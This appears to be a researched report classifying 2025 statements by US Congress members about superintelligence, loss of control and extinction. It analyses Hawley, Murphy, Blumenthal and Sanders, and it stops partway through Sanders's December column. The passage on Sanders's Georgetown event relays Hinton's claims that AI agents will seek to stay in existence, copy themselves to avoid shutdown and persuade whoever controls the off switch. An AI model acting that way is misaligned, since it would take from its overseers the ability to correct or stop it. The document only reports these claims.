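# Members of the US Congress who publicly voiced concern about superintelligence or human extinction in 2025

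## What counts as a statement of superintelligence or extinction concern

In 2025 a few members of the US Congress said publicly that advanced AI might escape human control or threaten humanity's survival. At the time, Congress was debating a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws, and several AI companies were saying they meant to build machines as capable as people.

The number of members counted depends heavily on what qualifies as a statement of concern. Words like "superintelligence" and "existential" also appear in speeches about China and in jokes about film robots, and a member who repeats a scientist's warning has not necessarily taken a view on it.

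### The terms

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that matches human ability across most intellectual tasks. *Superintelligence*, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), means AI that far exceeds human ability across most of those tasks. Researchers draw the boundaries somewhat differently. *A Definition of AGI* sets the bar for AGI at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) sets it at roughly the median person, reserves ASI for systems that are superhuman in virtually all domains, and treats the two as parts of one continuum with no exact threshold. OpenAI's 2018 charter, as quoted by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

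Legislators have set a lower bar for superintelligence. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (the Risk Evaluation Act), from Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, applies the term to AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across most domains, can work autonomously for long stretches, and might be able to modify itself in ways that get around human oversight. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's 2026 summary of their bill, also uses the words "match or exceed". A machine about as able as a person, which most researchers would call AGI, could therefore qualify as superintelligence under either text. Descriptions of AGI can also be broad enough to include superintelligence. In *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the transcript of a June 2025 hearing of the House Select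 Committee on the CCP, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, described AGI as AI that "meets or exceeds human capabilities". A member's choice between the two terms is thus weak evidence of concern, and what the member thinks the system might do is much better evidence.

*Loss of control* means a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. This definition is close to the one in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, defines it more strictly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The report also distinguishes an active form, where systems undermine the people overseeing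 them, from a passive form, where people hand over so many decisions that they gradually lose control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) collects several more definitions and finds no consensus on any of them.

The congressional wording is again the broadest. Hawley and Blumenthal listed seven alternatives for what counts as a loss-of-control scenario, joined by "or", so any one is enough. The first is that an AI system behaves contrary to its instructions or programming. Read literally, that includes a customer-service chatbot that ignores its instructions. A member who warns of "loss of control" might mean that or the end of human rule, and usually only the surrounding sentences show which.

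An *extinction claim* is a statement that AI could end humanity or permanently disempower it. The best-known example is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published in May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists among its signatories the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most honored researchers in the field. The sentence doesn't say how likely extinction is, and an extinction claim doesn't have to. In a July 2023 YouGov poll, 70 percent of 1,001 US voters agreed with the sentence, so a legislator who merely endorsed it took little political risk.

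Superintelligence and extinction are separate ideas, though people often conflate them. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the usual link between them: an AGI repeatedly improves itself until it far surpasses people, then pursues its own goals, which some authors argue would probably end in human extinction. Experts disagree about each step. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some consider extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior first. The count depends only on whether a member of Congress voiced concern, not on whether the concern was justified.

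### The test, and five kinds of statement

A statement counts if a sitting member of the House or Senate made it in 2025, outside a formal hearing. Floor speeches, essays, press releases, interviews and social media posts qualify. Statements by former officials do not count. This excludes former transportation secretary Pete Buttigieg's June 2025 warning that "we are still underreacting on AI", which appears in *Washington is waking up to AGI*, an issue of the weekly AI policy newsletter Transformer.

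Dates need checking because a remark listed under 2025 may be older. The If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about the dangers of superintelligence, has a page called *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?* that lists politicians' remarks under the heading of summer 2025. In one, a politician says nobody should ignore "thoughtful people, like Dr. Hinton" who worry about the end of humanity. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) had already quoted that remark in July 2024.

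Statements that pass the test still differ a great deal in what they commit the speaker to. Suppose a senator says, "Superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity." Small changes turn that invented sentence into something else:

| Kind of statement | The invented sentence | What the senator has asserted |
|---|---|---|
| Own-voice claim | "Superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity." | AI could end humanity. |
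| Reported claim | "Some of the people building superintelligent AI say it could wipe out humanity." | Other people believe this. |
| Industry aim or race with China | "Our companies are trying to build superintelligent AI, and China could get there first." | Someone wants to build it, and a rival might win. |
| Metaphor or hyperbole | "Superintelligent AI is Skynet, and this bill plugs it in." | The bill is bad. The danger stays vague. |
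| Other serious harm | "Superintelligent AI could wipe out half the jobs in my state." | AI could cause mass unemployment. |

A keyword search for "superintelligent" would return all five statements, and a careless tally would count five senators as afraid of extinction. Only the own-voice claim is good evidence of that fear. The same distinction applies to loss of control, where "we may not be able to shut these systems down" is an own-voice claim and "engineers tell me we may not be able to" is a reported one.

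The hardest distinction to draw is between own-voice and reported claims. Members don't usually repeat warnings they think are silly, so quoting a frightened scientist suggests some concern. Still, a member who says "some experts say" can disown the view later more easily than one who says "I believe". If the member adds "and I think they're right", the reported claim becomes an own-voice claim.

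Shortening a quotation can make a remark about someone else's testimony look like the speaker's own statement of concern. On the If Anyone Builds It page, Representative Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, appears to say that artificial superintelligence is "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". In the transcript of the June 2025 hearing, her sentence opens with "Mr. Beall, your testimony makes clear that", addressed to a witness. "Makes clear" suggests that she agrees, so reasonable people could classify her remark either way, but the shortened quotation hides this ambiguity from readers.

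Statements about a race are easier to classify. Representative Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, told the same hearing that the first country to reach ASI "will likely emerge as the superpower of the 21st ...". He plainly took superintelligence seriously, but he feared that the United States would come second. If a member worried instead that a Chinese system might escape *Chinese* control, that would count as a loss-of-control claim, even though it mentions China.

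A politician who mentions Skynet, the machine intelligence that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, may be sincerely frightened or may just want a good line. We can't tell which from the metaphor alone, so if a literal sentence follows it, we classify the statement by that sentence. A member may reasonably consider job loss, surveillance or harm to children more urgent than extinction. We label these concerns separately because AI could cause all of these harms while remaining fully under somebody's control.

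### Why hearings are set apart

This report does not count what Tokuda, Krishnamoorthi and Representative Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said at that hearing on June 25, 2025. Those are their best-known remarks on the subject, and Transformer quoted all three as signs that Washington was waking up to the issue, but the transcript supports leaving the remarks out.

The committee exists to study competition with the Chinese Communist Party, and the hearing's subtitle was *Why U.S. AI Must Lead*. Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* and described a rogue AI army that had "broken loose from human control". Three sentences later he warned that China wanted to dominate AGI, which would "surveil and suppress us". He may well have feared both, but almost any worry about AI raised at that hearing was going to become a worry about China.

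Witnesses also influence what members say. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had told the committee that besides the commercial race with China there was a race toward superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time". Johnson later made his much-quoted remark that he suspected the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". He then said "We have got to win" and asked about the risks of putting data centers abroad. Later he asked whether too much attention to safety would slow the country down. The much-quoted remark alone would probably give readers the wrong idea of what he asked.

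Members of Congress and witnesses use stock phrases at hearings, even when no witness has prompted the member. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, cites both Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, and William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia as saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle. Booker said this at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have borrowed the phrase from Dally. It was in common use, which makes it poor evidence of what either man had worked out for himself.

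Time was also short. The June hearing lasted 100 minutes, with sixteen members and three witnesses, and each member had about five minutes for questions and answers. Tokuda spent most of hers on agency budgets and on what AI companies owe the public. At the end she asked whether loss of control could give rise to an independent AGI or ASI "actor", but she ran out of time and requested written answers. Asking whether something is possible doesn't commit a member to thinking that it is.

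Excluding hearings removes remarks that may have been entirely sincere, and it may make the number of concerned members look smaller than it was. But the remaining statements are mostly on topics that members chose themselves, although reporters also influence the topics in interviews. Any member who repeated a hearing remark in an essay or a post is still counted.

### Congress in 2025, and what members had said before

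Republicans held the majority in both chambers in 2025, with John Thune as Senate Majority Leader and Mike Johnson as Speaker of the House. The majority party chairs the committees and largely controls which bills reach a vote. The member who introduces a bill is its *sponsor*, and members who add their names are *cosponsors*. The bill then goes to a committee, a step called *referral*, and most bills never leave committee. Hawley, for instance, sponsored the Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025 with Blumenthal as cosponsor, and it went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation.

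A member risks little politically by signing on to a bill that nobody expects to advance, but more in a roll-call vote, where the clerk records each member's vote by name. Bills that have not passed by the end of a two-year Congress die and must be reintroduced. The 119th Congress runs from January 2025 to January 2027, so a bill introduced in 2025 remains pending, at least formally, through the end of 2026.

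Congressional concern about AI predates 2025. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) dates the first congressional hearing on AI to 2016, when Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, spoke of an "inflection point" and called for much more investment. Alarm rose in the spring of 2023, and by July 2024 *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* described US policymakers who acknowledged extreme risks and wanted a standard definition of AGI. Others were already becoming less alarmed. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had declared himself "freaked out" by the most advanced systems in 2023, said a year later that he would need to know the specific harm before legislating. His Republican co-chair on the House AI task force, Jay Obernolte, also of California, said that the dangers did not include "an army of evil robots". According to Bloomberg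 Government's *AI Leader Obernolte to Steer Policy Push in Incoming Congress*, that task force of twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats held 25 hearings and roundtables in ten months. But in ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, from September 2024, lawmakers and lobbyists pointed to the lack of movement on any bill to regulate AI. A Transformer writer who compared the mood of June 2025 with that of spring 2023 found the new concern "more grounded, more action-oriented, and more durable", but admitted that this might be wishful thinking.

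## Prepared speeches, essays and press statements

Senators usually prepare speeches and essays with staff and can cut any sentence they would rather not defend. A prepared text is also the natural place for a member of Congress to argue at length that AI might end humanity. Two senators produced long texts on advanced AI in 2025. Josh Hawley attacked the technology in a September speech to conservatives. Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, published an essay in June and also gave a speech in Paris.

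Both men were alarmed and mentioned AGI, but they talked mostly about jobs and the owners of the technology companies. Neither said that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently take power away from it, though Murphy wrote one sentence that amounts to a fairly weak claim about loss of control.

### Hawley's speech of September 4

Hawley spoke at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington, a gathering of the nationalist wing of the American right. His prepared text opens with the *Epic of Gilgamesh*, in which a king searches for a plant that restores youth, finds it, and loses it to a serpent. Hawley took the moral to be that mortality is part of being human, and said the "tech barons" of Silicon Valley had not learned it.

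Hawley thought the desire for money could not explain the fervor of AI's loudest advocates. He said many of them quietly believe that AI will reinvent human existence. He called their outlook transhumanism, which Adams (2025) explained as an ideology of moving beyond natural human limits, including death, in *Hawley Decries Transhumanism as Elitists' Contempt for Common People*. Hawley traced it to Julian Huxley, a biologist and eugenicist who wrote in 1957 that man would "transcend himself".

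Hawley mentioned superintelligence only once in the text, when he said that the transhumanist vision drove the race for AI, for AGI "and super-intelligence, and beyond", toward a day when people have no bodies and live forever in the cloud. He was describing what he thinks the industry wants, and he didn't say whether anyone could build a superintelligence, when it might arrive, or what it might do to people. He objects to abandoning the human body, and he presented superintelligence as a stage on the way there.

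He next asked whether America could survive the technologists' quest for immortality, and answered that it could not. His reason was political, though out of context the answer might sound like a prediction about human survival. He believes that the republic depends on the worth and liberty of the common man, that transhumanists deny that worth, and that AI threatens that liberty.

Huxley had written that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings", and Hawley based his argument about worth on the words "a few of us". He argued that transhumanism is a project for an elite because it is about overcoming common limits and weaknesses. In his view, farmers, assembly-line workers and construction workers live by their bodies, so they have no place in a utopia made of silicon. He concluded that the transhumanists' goal "means replacing common people". The threat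 he described here comes from people who look down on ordinary workers and want to rule in their place, although the phrase could also appear in a speech about extinction.

Hawley began his argument about liberty with the last twenty years of consumer technology. He said that smartphones, social media and algorithms had each transferred power from the public to the technology companies, and that AI would entrench those companies' position. He then said that self-driving vehicles would put 3.5 million truckers, and twice as many drivers for companies such as Uber, out of work almost at once. Factory workers would lose their jobs next, he said, followed by people in fast-food restaurants, banks and customer service. He also cited an unnamed chief executive who had predicted that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years.

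That executive was almost certainly Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, attributed nearly the same warning to him in a December speech printed in the Congressional Record (2025). Amodei had also signed the 2023 statement about the risk of extinction from AI, so Hawley could have quoted him on extinction but chose to quote him on jobs. That is good evidence of which danger Hawley wanted his audience to remember, though it doesn't prove that he dismissed the larger one.

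Just after the passage on jobs, Hawley described the worst future in the speech. If AI continued undirected, he said, Americans would face "a caste system of a new and cruel type", in which genetically modified people ruled over everyone else with the help of AI. Earlier he had said that transhumanists want to rule in the common man's place "Forever". If a tiny elite ruled everyone else forever, most of humanity would permanently lose its power, which is arguably about as bad as rule by machines.

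The passage warns of concentrated power, which is a serious harm but not extinction. In the caste system Hawley described, some humans remain in charge and use AI as a tool. He also presented permanent rule as something the transhumanists want, without saying that they could achieve it.

Hawley then said that this was only one possible future, and made four proposals for avoiding it:

1. Guarantee every American the right to a vocation, meaning work that can support a family. Hawley would reserve most jobs for humans. Only humans could drive cars and trucks, enter into contracts, advise on critical medical treatments or act as legal agents.
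2. Give people property rights in certain kinds of data, make companies that use the data liable to lawsuits, and repeal Section 230, the law that shields internet platforms from most suits over what their users post. He said that AI models had already trained on enough copyrighted work to fill the Library of Congress 22 times.
3. Add guardrails. Companies would have to report each time they replaced a worker with a machine, the government would inspect all frontier AI systems, meaning the most advanced ones, and technical standards would bar harmful interactions with children.
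4. Leave the states free to regulate AI until Congress acts. Hawley recalled the defeat of the ten-year moratorium that summer and wanted it to "stay dead".

Hawley's one-sentence call for government inspection is the part of the speech closest to what people worried about loss of control usually ask for. He said the purpose was to understand "what the tech titans plan to build and deploy", and he said nothing about what a system might do against its makers' wishes. He then said that protecting children should be the "lodestar" for guardrails, citing internal rules at Meta that permitted sensual conversations between chatbots and children, and a teenager whom ChatGPT had encouraged to commit suicide.

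Hawley's proposal on jobs is much more drastic than his proposal on inspections. A rule that only humans may drive would ban self-driving vehicles, however safe they were. He was willing to ban that technology to protect truckers' livelihoods, but asked only for inspections of systems that might become superintelligent. Someone who thought those systems could kill everybody would probably have asked to ban them and only inspect self-driving vehicles.

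#### What he said at the podium

According to UnHerd (2025), a British opinion site that covered the speech that day, Hawley said when he delivered it that people who try to transcend their humanity risk losing it, "and enslaving everyone around them". The last five words are not in the prepared text. They make the warning harsher, but the enslavers are still the transhumanists, so the classification stays the same.

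The exact wording of the speech is also somewhat uncertain. UnHerd mistakenly named the novelist Aldous Huxley instead of his brother Julian. Adams quoted Hawley as listing "common laws" among the things that transhumanists want to overcome, but the prepared text has "common loves". Both reporters may have relied on what they heard. Neither mentioned superintelligence or the inspection of frontier systems, so the evidence that Hawley spoke about either comes from the prepared text.

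Four days later, the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *ICYMI* (2025) reprinted excerpts for voters and journalists under a headline stating that AI "Threatens the Working Man". The excerpts covered the common man, unemployment, children and the difference between creatures and gods. His staff left out the only sentence on superintelligence and the only one on inspecting frontier systems.

Readers with very different views of AI understood the speech similarly. Pethokoukis (2025), who strongly favors technological growth, attacked it in *Luddite's lament*. He summarized Hawley as claiming that Silicon Valley elites were plotting to displace working people and set up a tiered society. The text also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people worry about extinction. One commenter there wanted to build alliances with Hawley to slow down reckless AGI development, but conceded that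 he might be less "tuned into" existential risk than the site's typical reader. The concession carries some weight because the commenter had good reason to present a senator as sharing the site's concerns.

#### Hawley's other statements

We found no speech, essay or interview from 2025 in which Hawley makes an extinction claim in his own voice, but he may have made one, since senators give many interviews and few are transcribed. His interests looked much the same in January 2026, when Axios published *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* (2026). In it, he named electricity rates and the protection of children from chatbots as the issues Republicans should rally around. Axios added fear for jobs, and described him as a possible 2028 presidential candidate betting that such issues could turn his party against the big technology companies.

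The title of Hawley (2026), "AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It" (*Hawley Op-Ed*), sounds like a warning about loss of control. Hawley published the essay in June 2026, so it is evidence of his views nine months after the conference rather than a statement from 2025.

### Murphy's essay and his Paris speech

Murphy published his essay on Substack on June 16, 2025. Axios reported that he had visited Silicon Valley in March and met with leading AI companies, venture capitalists, whistleblowers and academics. An aide said the companies and investors had made clear to him that they thought everything was worth it to win against China. Murphy came away skeptical. He had also watched Sam Altman of OpenAI and other executives embrace regulation on visits to Capitol Hill, then back away from it after Donald Trump returned to office.

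In the essay, Murphy called the industry's argument about China a "fraud", though he agreed with part of it. He wanted America to have the jobs and political power that would come from dominating the AI market, and he wanted American standards to apply to AI, but he claimed that an unregulated industry would deliver neither.

Senator Chris Murphy's first reason, according to long extracts released by his office, was that AI would destroy more jobs than it created, and that companies would send many of the new ones to countries with lower labor costs, as other industries have done. America could then lead the world in AI while its workers gained little.

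His second reason was that China also regulates AI. The industry assumes that American rules would hold back American companies while Chinese companies faced no limits. Murphy replied that China had begun building a system of AI rules between 2021 and 2023, covering ethics, data protection, safety and security, and had still produced DeepSeek's advanced model. He inferred that regulation and innovation can coexist. DeepSeek might have done better without the rules, but its success is evidence against the idea that any regulation means losing the race.

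Murphy then argued that winning might not be worth much. He wrote that AGI without limits "could eliminate so many jobs and undermine so many of our values" that China would be glad America had rushed to build it. He warned that China might win "because we destroy ourselves along the race route". He was describing an America ruined by unemployment and cultural decay, and elsewhere in the essay he wrote that the nation would "rot from the inside out". The line about destroying ourselves is the most apocalyptic in the extracts and would probably read as an extinction claim by itself, but it can't be one in context because China has to survive in order to win.

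The word "existential" is just as unreliable as a sign of concern about extinction. Murphy used it in the essay to describe the industry's position that losing the AI market to China would be an "existential threat to our safety". His press office announced that he had warned of the "existential risks" that AI posed to "America's economy and collective well-being".

#### The sentence about control

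Murphy wrote that every executive he met had "admitted that they had built a machine that they could not understand or control". This sentence is harder to classify because it comes right after his complaint that the companies were in too much of a hurry to explain how their language models reach conclusions.

Murphy attributed this claim to the executives, but he wrote that they "admitted" it, not that they "believed" or "feared" it. People can only admit things that are true, so Murphy was vouching for what they told him. A reader would reasonably conclude that he, too, thought these machines were beyond their makers' control.

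His use of "control" is less clear. The sentence before it is about explanation, and Murphy may have conflated explanation with control. An executive can say that nobody fully understands how a model produces its answers without meaning that nobody can shut it down. Murphy was also writing about products that companies were already selling in 2025 and could still withdraw. So he probably meant that the makers couldn't reliably predict or direct what their models would do. This falls within loss of control if we interpret "direct" loosely, but it is a much weaker claim than saying that AI systems will escape or resist human authority.

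We count it as a reported claim about loss of control that Murphy plainly endorsed. No other sentence in Hawley's speech or the released parts of Murphy's essay goes that far. In the extracts, Murphy uses it as evidence that the companies are reckless, and the harms he describes are lost jobs and damaged values. The extracts do not include the next step in most arguments for extinction risk, which is to consider what happens when a machine that its makers cannot control becomes more capable than they are.

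Journalists emphasized different parts of the essay. Transformer wrote that Pete Buttigieg's warning about AI echoed Murphy's piece, and presented both as part of a shift in Washington that extended beyond the House hearing on AGI. Perrigo (2025), in a profile published in August for *TIME100 AI 2025*, summarized the essay as a warning of mass job loss and societal upheaval, which is closer to Murphy's own emphasis. Murphy told Perrigo that AI would be "good politics for whichever party takes more seriously the threat to jobs". The remark suggests that jobs were the part of the subject on which he expected to build a following. It does not make his concern insincere, since politicians often believe the things that help them.

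#### Paris

Murphy repeated and widened the argument in a speech at the Paris Institute of Political Studies, during a congressional trip to France and Romania. The exact date is uncertain, but the speech must have been in 2025. His office's *Murphy Delivers Speech on Dangers of Unregulated AI During CODEL to Europe* says that Vice President J.D. Vance had addressed an AI summit "earlier this year", and Vance gave that address in Paris in February 2025.

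Much of the speech was a reply to Vance. The vice president had said that the White House refused to see AI as a purely disruptive technology that would inevitably automate away American labor. Murphy answered that unregulated AI would do exactly that. Vance had also said he wanted the internet to be a safe place in the age of AI, and Murphy objected that Vance had not endorsed any rules to make it safe. Murphy also expected large benefits from AI, including faster medical advances, cheaper production and more efficient administration, and thought it would probably matter more than the printing press.

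He also returned to the subject of China. In his view, Beijing would be delighted if Americans and Europeans served as "guinea pigs" for the technology, and would like to see the American economy collapse, fake video and audio spread chaos, and young people become more isolated "as robot friends replace real friends". This part of the speech is about what his office called the "spiritual health" of Americans. He worries that people will hand over friendship to machines that work as their makers intend, a concern that has no close counterpart in most writing about extinction.

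In his strongest words in Paris, Murphy said that if Europe and the United States failed to protect themselves from the technology, "we won't have democracies to be able to protect the values" they care about, and that they would no longer be able to debate policy. That would be an enormous loss of power for ordinary people, but Murphy did not say that AI systems would take that power. He blamed company leaders, whom he described as full of "dangerous hubris" and racing to deploy and profit, and he said that AI and AGI could destroy the "already fraying fabric" of the country. The released extracts contain no warning about losing control of AI.

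*Murphy In Munich On AI*, from Senator Chris Murphy's office, reports similar remarks at the Munich Security Conference. They probably date from February 2026, so they don't belong in a list of statements from 2025. Murphy also posted about AI on social media in November 2025, but that post needs to be read separately because it isn't part of this argument about jobs and China.

### What Hawley and Blumenthal said about their bill

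On September 29, 25 days after the conference speech, Hawley introduced the Risk Evaluation Act with Richard Blumenthal. The bill names "existential threats to humanity" and raises nationalization as a possible response if artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise. The two senators' statements that day gave no indication of this.

The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) describes a Department of Energy program that would track AI safety concerns related to national security, civil liberties and labor protections. Hawley said that Congress must not let these three things "take a back seat to AI". He called the bill "common-sense testing and oversight" of the most advanced systems, meant to help Congress and the public learn more about the risks.

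In his statement, Blumenthal complained that AI companies had rushed to market with products that were unsafe and often lacked basic testing. He wanted a federal body to examine models for "threats to infrastructure, labor markets, and civil liberties". Its research, he said, would help the public enjoy the benefits of AI while avoiding many of its "pitfalls", a mild word given that he sponsored a bill about existential threats. Threats to infrastructure could include a very serious attack or accident, but he did not say that AI systems might cause one by escaping control.

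The difference between the bill and the statements has two plausible explanations. The senators may have taken superintelligence seriously but decided that voters and colleagues would respond better to jobs and civil liberties. Or staff or outside experts may have supplied the more frightening language, while the senators cared mainly about the things they mentioned. The first explanation fits Hawley reasonably well, since he had already spoken of superintelligence that month. We can't tell from the statements alone which is right, but it doesn't much matter for counting public statements. On launch day neither senator told the public that he was worried about superintelligence, loss of control or extinction, though both made a different kind of commitment by putting their names to a bill that mentions all three.

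This leaves very little from Blumenthal outside hearings. A search for op-eds he published in 2025 found none, so his launch press statement is the best evidence of what he chose to say in a prepared text. The search did not cover his interviews, where he may have been more outspoken. The press statement alone does not justify listing him as having voiced fear of superintelligence.

### Speeches on the Senate and House floor

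Members choose the subjects of their floor speeches, which the *Congressional Record* prints. A search of the 2025 *Record* for AI together with "superintelligence", "artificial general intelligence" or "existential" found only one speech that brought up a threat to human control of the planet, which Sanders gave on December 8.

Other senators spoke about AI without discussing superintelligence or human extinction. On January 27, Senator Chuck Schumer of New York, the Democratic leader, responded to the release of DeepSeek's model. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Schumer (2025) repeated the description of the release as a "Sputnik moment" for America and warned that competitors would use every opportunity to overtake the United States. He said that Congress had to lead or the country would fall behind. His concern was a race with China, and he treated faster progress in AI as desirable.

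In *AI Civil Rights Act*, a June 3 speech that did not discuss superintelligence, a senator objected that the state-law moratorium would stop states from acting against advertisements for dangerous weight-loss drugs aimed at teenage girls, algorithms that deny medical care to the elderly, and biased hiring tools (Merkley, 2025). The *Record* attributes the speech to Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat. This may well be a mistake, because the speaker says he wrote the AI Civil Rights Act, and Edward Markey of Massachusetts sponsored a bill of that name.

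He cited a letter from 260 state lawmakers, half Republicans and half Democrats, and another from 40 state attorneys general. He warned about AI "in the wrong hands", which is a concern about people misusing it. The closest he came to describing a catastrophe was relaying one expert's view that the moratorium's wording was so broad that it could "break the internet itself", a danger posed by the Republican provision rather than by any AI system. The speech shows that a member could fight the moratorium as hard as anyone in the Senate without stating a view on extinction.

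The House is harder to judge. In the Congressional Record's *Technology* index for 2025, none of the subject headings from the start of the House list through "Nuclear energy" mentions superintelligence, AGI or extinction. The House remarks listed under "Artificial intelligence" are about AI literacy in schools, the government's purchase and use of AI, and American leadership in making AI systems robust and safe. Related entries concern terrorists' use of generative AI, the impersonation of federal officials with it, and the use of AI to decide what Medicare covers. The check did not cover the later House headings or the index of Senate remarks.

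Even a complete check of the index could miss relevant speeches, because its headings usually name the bill or occasion and leave out what the member said. If a representative warned about the end of humanity during a speech on data centers, the speech would be indexed only under data centers. The headings printed above the speeches are no more informative. Schumer's remarks about falling behind China and Sanders's remarks about human control of the planet both appear in the *Record* under "Artificial Intelligence". To rule out similar speeches by other members, someone would have to search the full text of the year's proceedings in both chambers, including the written remarks that House members add afterward.

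## Interviews, social media posts and other short remarks

Sanders made at least nine public statements about AI between the summer and the end of 2025, including his floor speech. He is the only member whose view of losing control over AI we can follow for several months. His view changed, though less than his December statements alone might suggest. Most other members left only a post or a sentence or two, and even the year of several of those remarks is hard to establish.

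### Sanders from summer to December

The earliest of the nine is Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Reveals the AI ‘Doomsday Scenario’ That Worries Top Experts*, an interview from the summer of 2025, probably July. Sanders first said that workers had become far more productive over the past fifty years while corporations took almost all the gains, and he feared that AI would repeat the pattern. He called this "the most important issue" and proposed a 32-hour work week with no loss of pay. He also worried about the mental health and well-being of people who spend their days talking to chatbots.

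The interviewer later asked whether the experts Sanders had consulted shared his concern. Sanders said that he had spoken two hours earlier to one of the world's leading experts on AI, whom he did not name, and that experts disagreed about jobs and about control. Some expected massive job losses, and he said, "I tend to agree with them." He then said that "very, very knowledgeable people" worried that humans would not be able to control the technology and that AI would dominate society. He called the possibility that AI "may be able to control us" "kind of the doomsday scenario", but didn't say whether he shared the worry.

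This contrast is the best reason for treating the doomsday remark as a claim Sanders was reporting. He had sided with the pessimists on jobs a few sentences earlier, so he could have done the same on control. When the interviewer next asked whether he was personally optimistic or pessimistic about AI, Sanders talked about Donald Trump, the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, and his hope that AI could help to end poverty. If he had concluded that machines might take over, he would probably have mentioned it there.

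Sanders introduced the scenario with the words "This is not science fiction", which shows that he thought the worry deserved respect. The If Anyone Builds It website reprints his remark but leaves out that sentence, the closest he came to endorsing the scenario. The site's cut to Tokuda's remark had the opposite effect, so carelessness is a more likely explanation than bias.

#### Jobs, soldiers and an evening with Hinton

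In October Sanders released a report whose main finding was that AI could replace up to 97 million American jobs in ten years, an estimate that came from a ChatGPT-based model (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*). His proposals included a tax on companies that replace workers with machines, seats for workers on corporate boards, and a ban on stock buybacks. These might spread the profits of AI more fairly, but they would do nothing about a system that its makers could not control. Fox News published his op-ed *AI must benefit everyone, not just a handful of billionaires* the same day as the report. It began with the disagreement over who would benefit from AI "and who will be hurt".

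On November 18 Sanders interviewed Geoffrey Hinton in front of an audience at Georgetown University. (The university's own recap gives the date as Tuesday, November 19, but that Tuesday was the 18th, the date in Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders and ‘Godfather of AI’ to Discuss the Future of Artificial Intelligence*.) The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, attributed the evening's warnings about control to Hinton:

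- He said that AI agents, meaning systems that pursue goals over many steps, would develop goals of their own along the way. One of these would be to stay in existence.
- He said that when people tried to turn such systems off, the systems would try to copy themselves to other computers, and that researchers had started to see this.
- He compared AI systems to politicians, who begin by wanting to do good and soon realize that they need more control to do it.
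- He said that people could not rely on switching the systems off, because the systems would persuade whoever was in charge of the switch.

Sanders talked mainly about inequality. He said that the struggle over AI was about "who controls it and who benefits from it", which assumes that someone can control AI. Hinton questioned that assumption on the same stage.

According to Georgetown Institute of Politics and Public Service's *AI* (2025), Sanders closed by asking the students to raise their hands if AI worried them, and almost all of them did. He connected this with the working-class audiences he had met around the country, who feared for their jobs. The students may have had a different worry, since one of them told The Hoya that it felt as though Hinton was talking about how AI "is going to take over the world".

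Sanders's choice of guest is still some evidence of concern. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI, and anyone who invites him should expect to hear about machines taking over. If Sanders cared only about wages, he could have invited a labor economist. But Hinton also talks a lot about unemployment, and Sanders's office had advertised a discussion of AI's effects on the country, the world economy and the working class.

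Around the same time, Sanders told NBC News that armies would soon have "robotic soldiers". He argued that politicians sometimes hesitate to start wars because people will die, and that they might hesitate less if they would lose only robots. Washington Examiner's *Sanders warns AI spells ‘crazy’ implications for warfare and humanity* (2025) reports the interview. The argument is serious, but it depends on the robots obeying orders. If they were likely to turn on their own side, politicians would have a new reason to avoid war. Sanders also wanted to break up OpenAI and other leading AI companies, and worried about teenagers who had AI as their best friends. The Examiner quoted nothing from him about machines escaping human control.

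#### The Guardian column and the Senate speech

Sanders gave the subject much more prominence in December. In the first week, he published the column *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now* in the Guardian, a British newspaper. In its opening paragraph, he wrote of "a very real fear" that a super-intelligent AI could replace humans "in controlling the planet".

It is unclear from the opening of the column whether Sanders shared the fear, because "a very real fear" can mean that a fear is well founded or only that people sincerely feel it. The CNN host Jake Tapper used the phrase in the second sense later that month, when he asked Hinton whether an AI takeover was "a very real fear of yours".

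Sanders was clearer at the end of the column, where he asked whether AI was an existential threat to human control of the planet. He recalled HAL, the computer that rebels against a spaceship's crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He then repeated what Hinton had told him, that it was only a matter of time before AI became smarter than humans. He asked whether humans might then lose their ability to control the planet, and followed with "How do we stop that extraordinary threat?"

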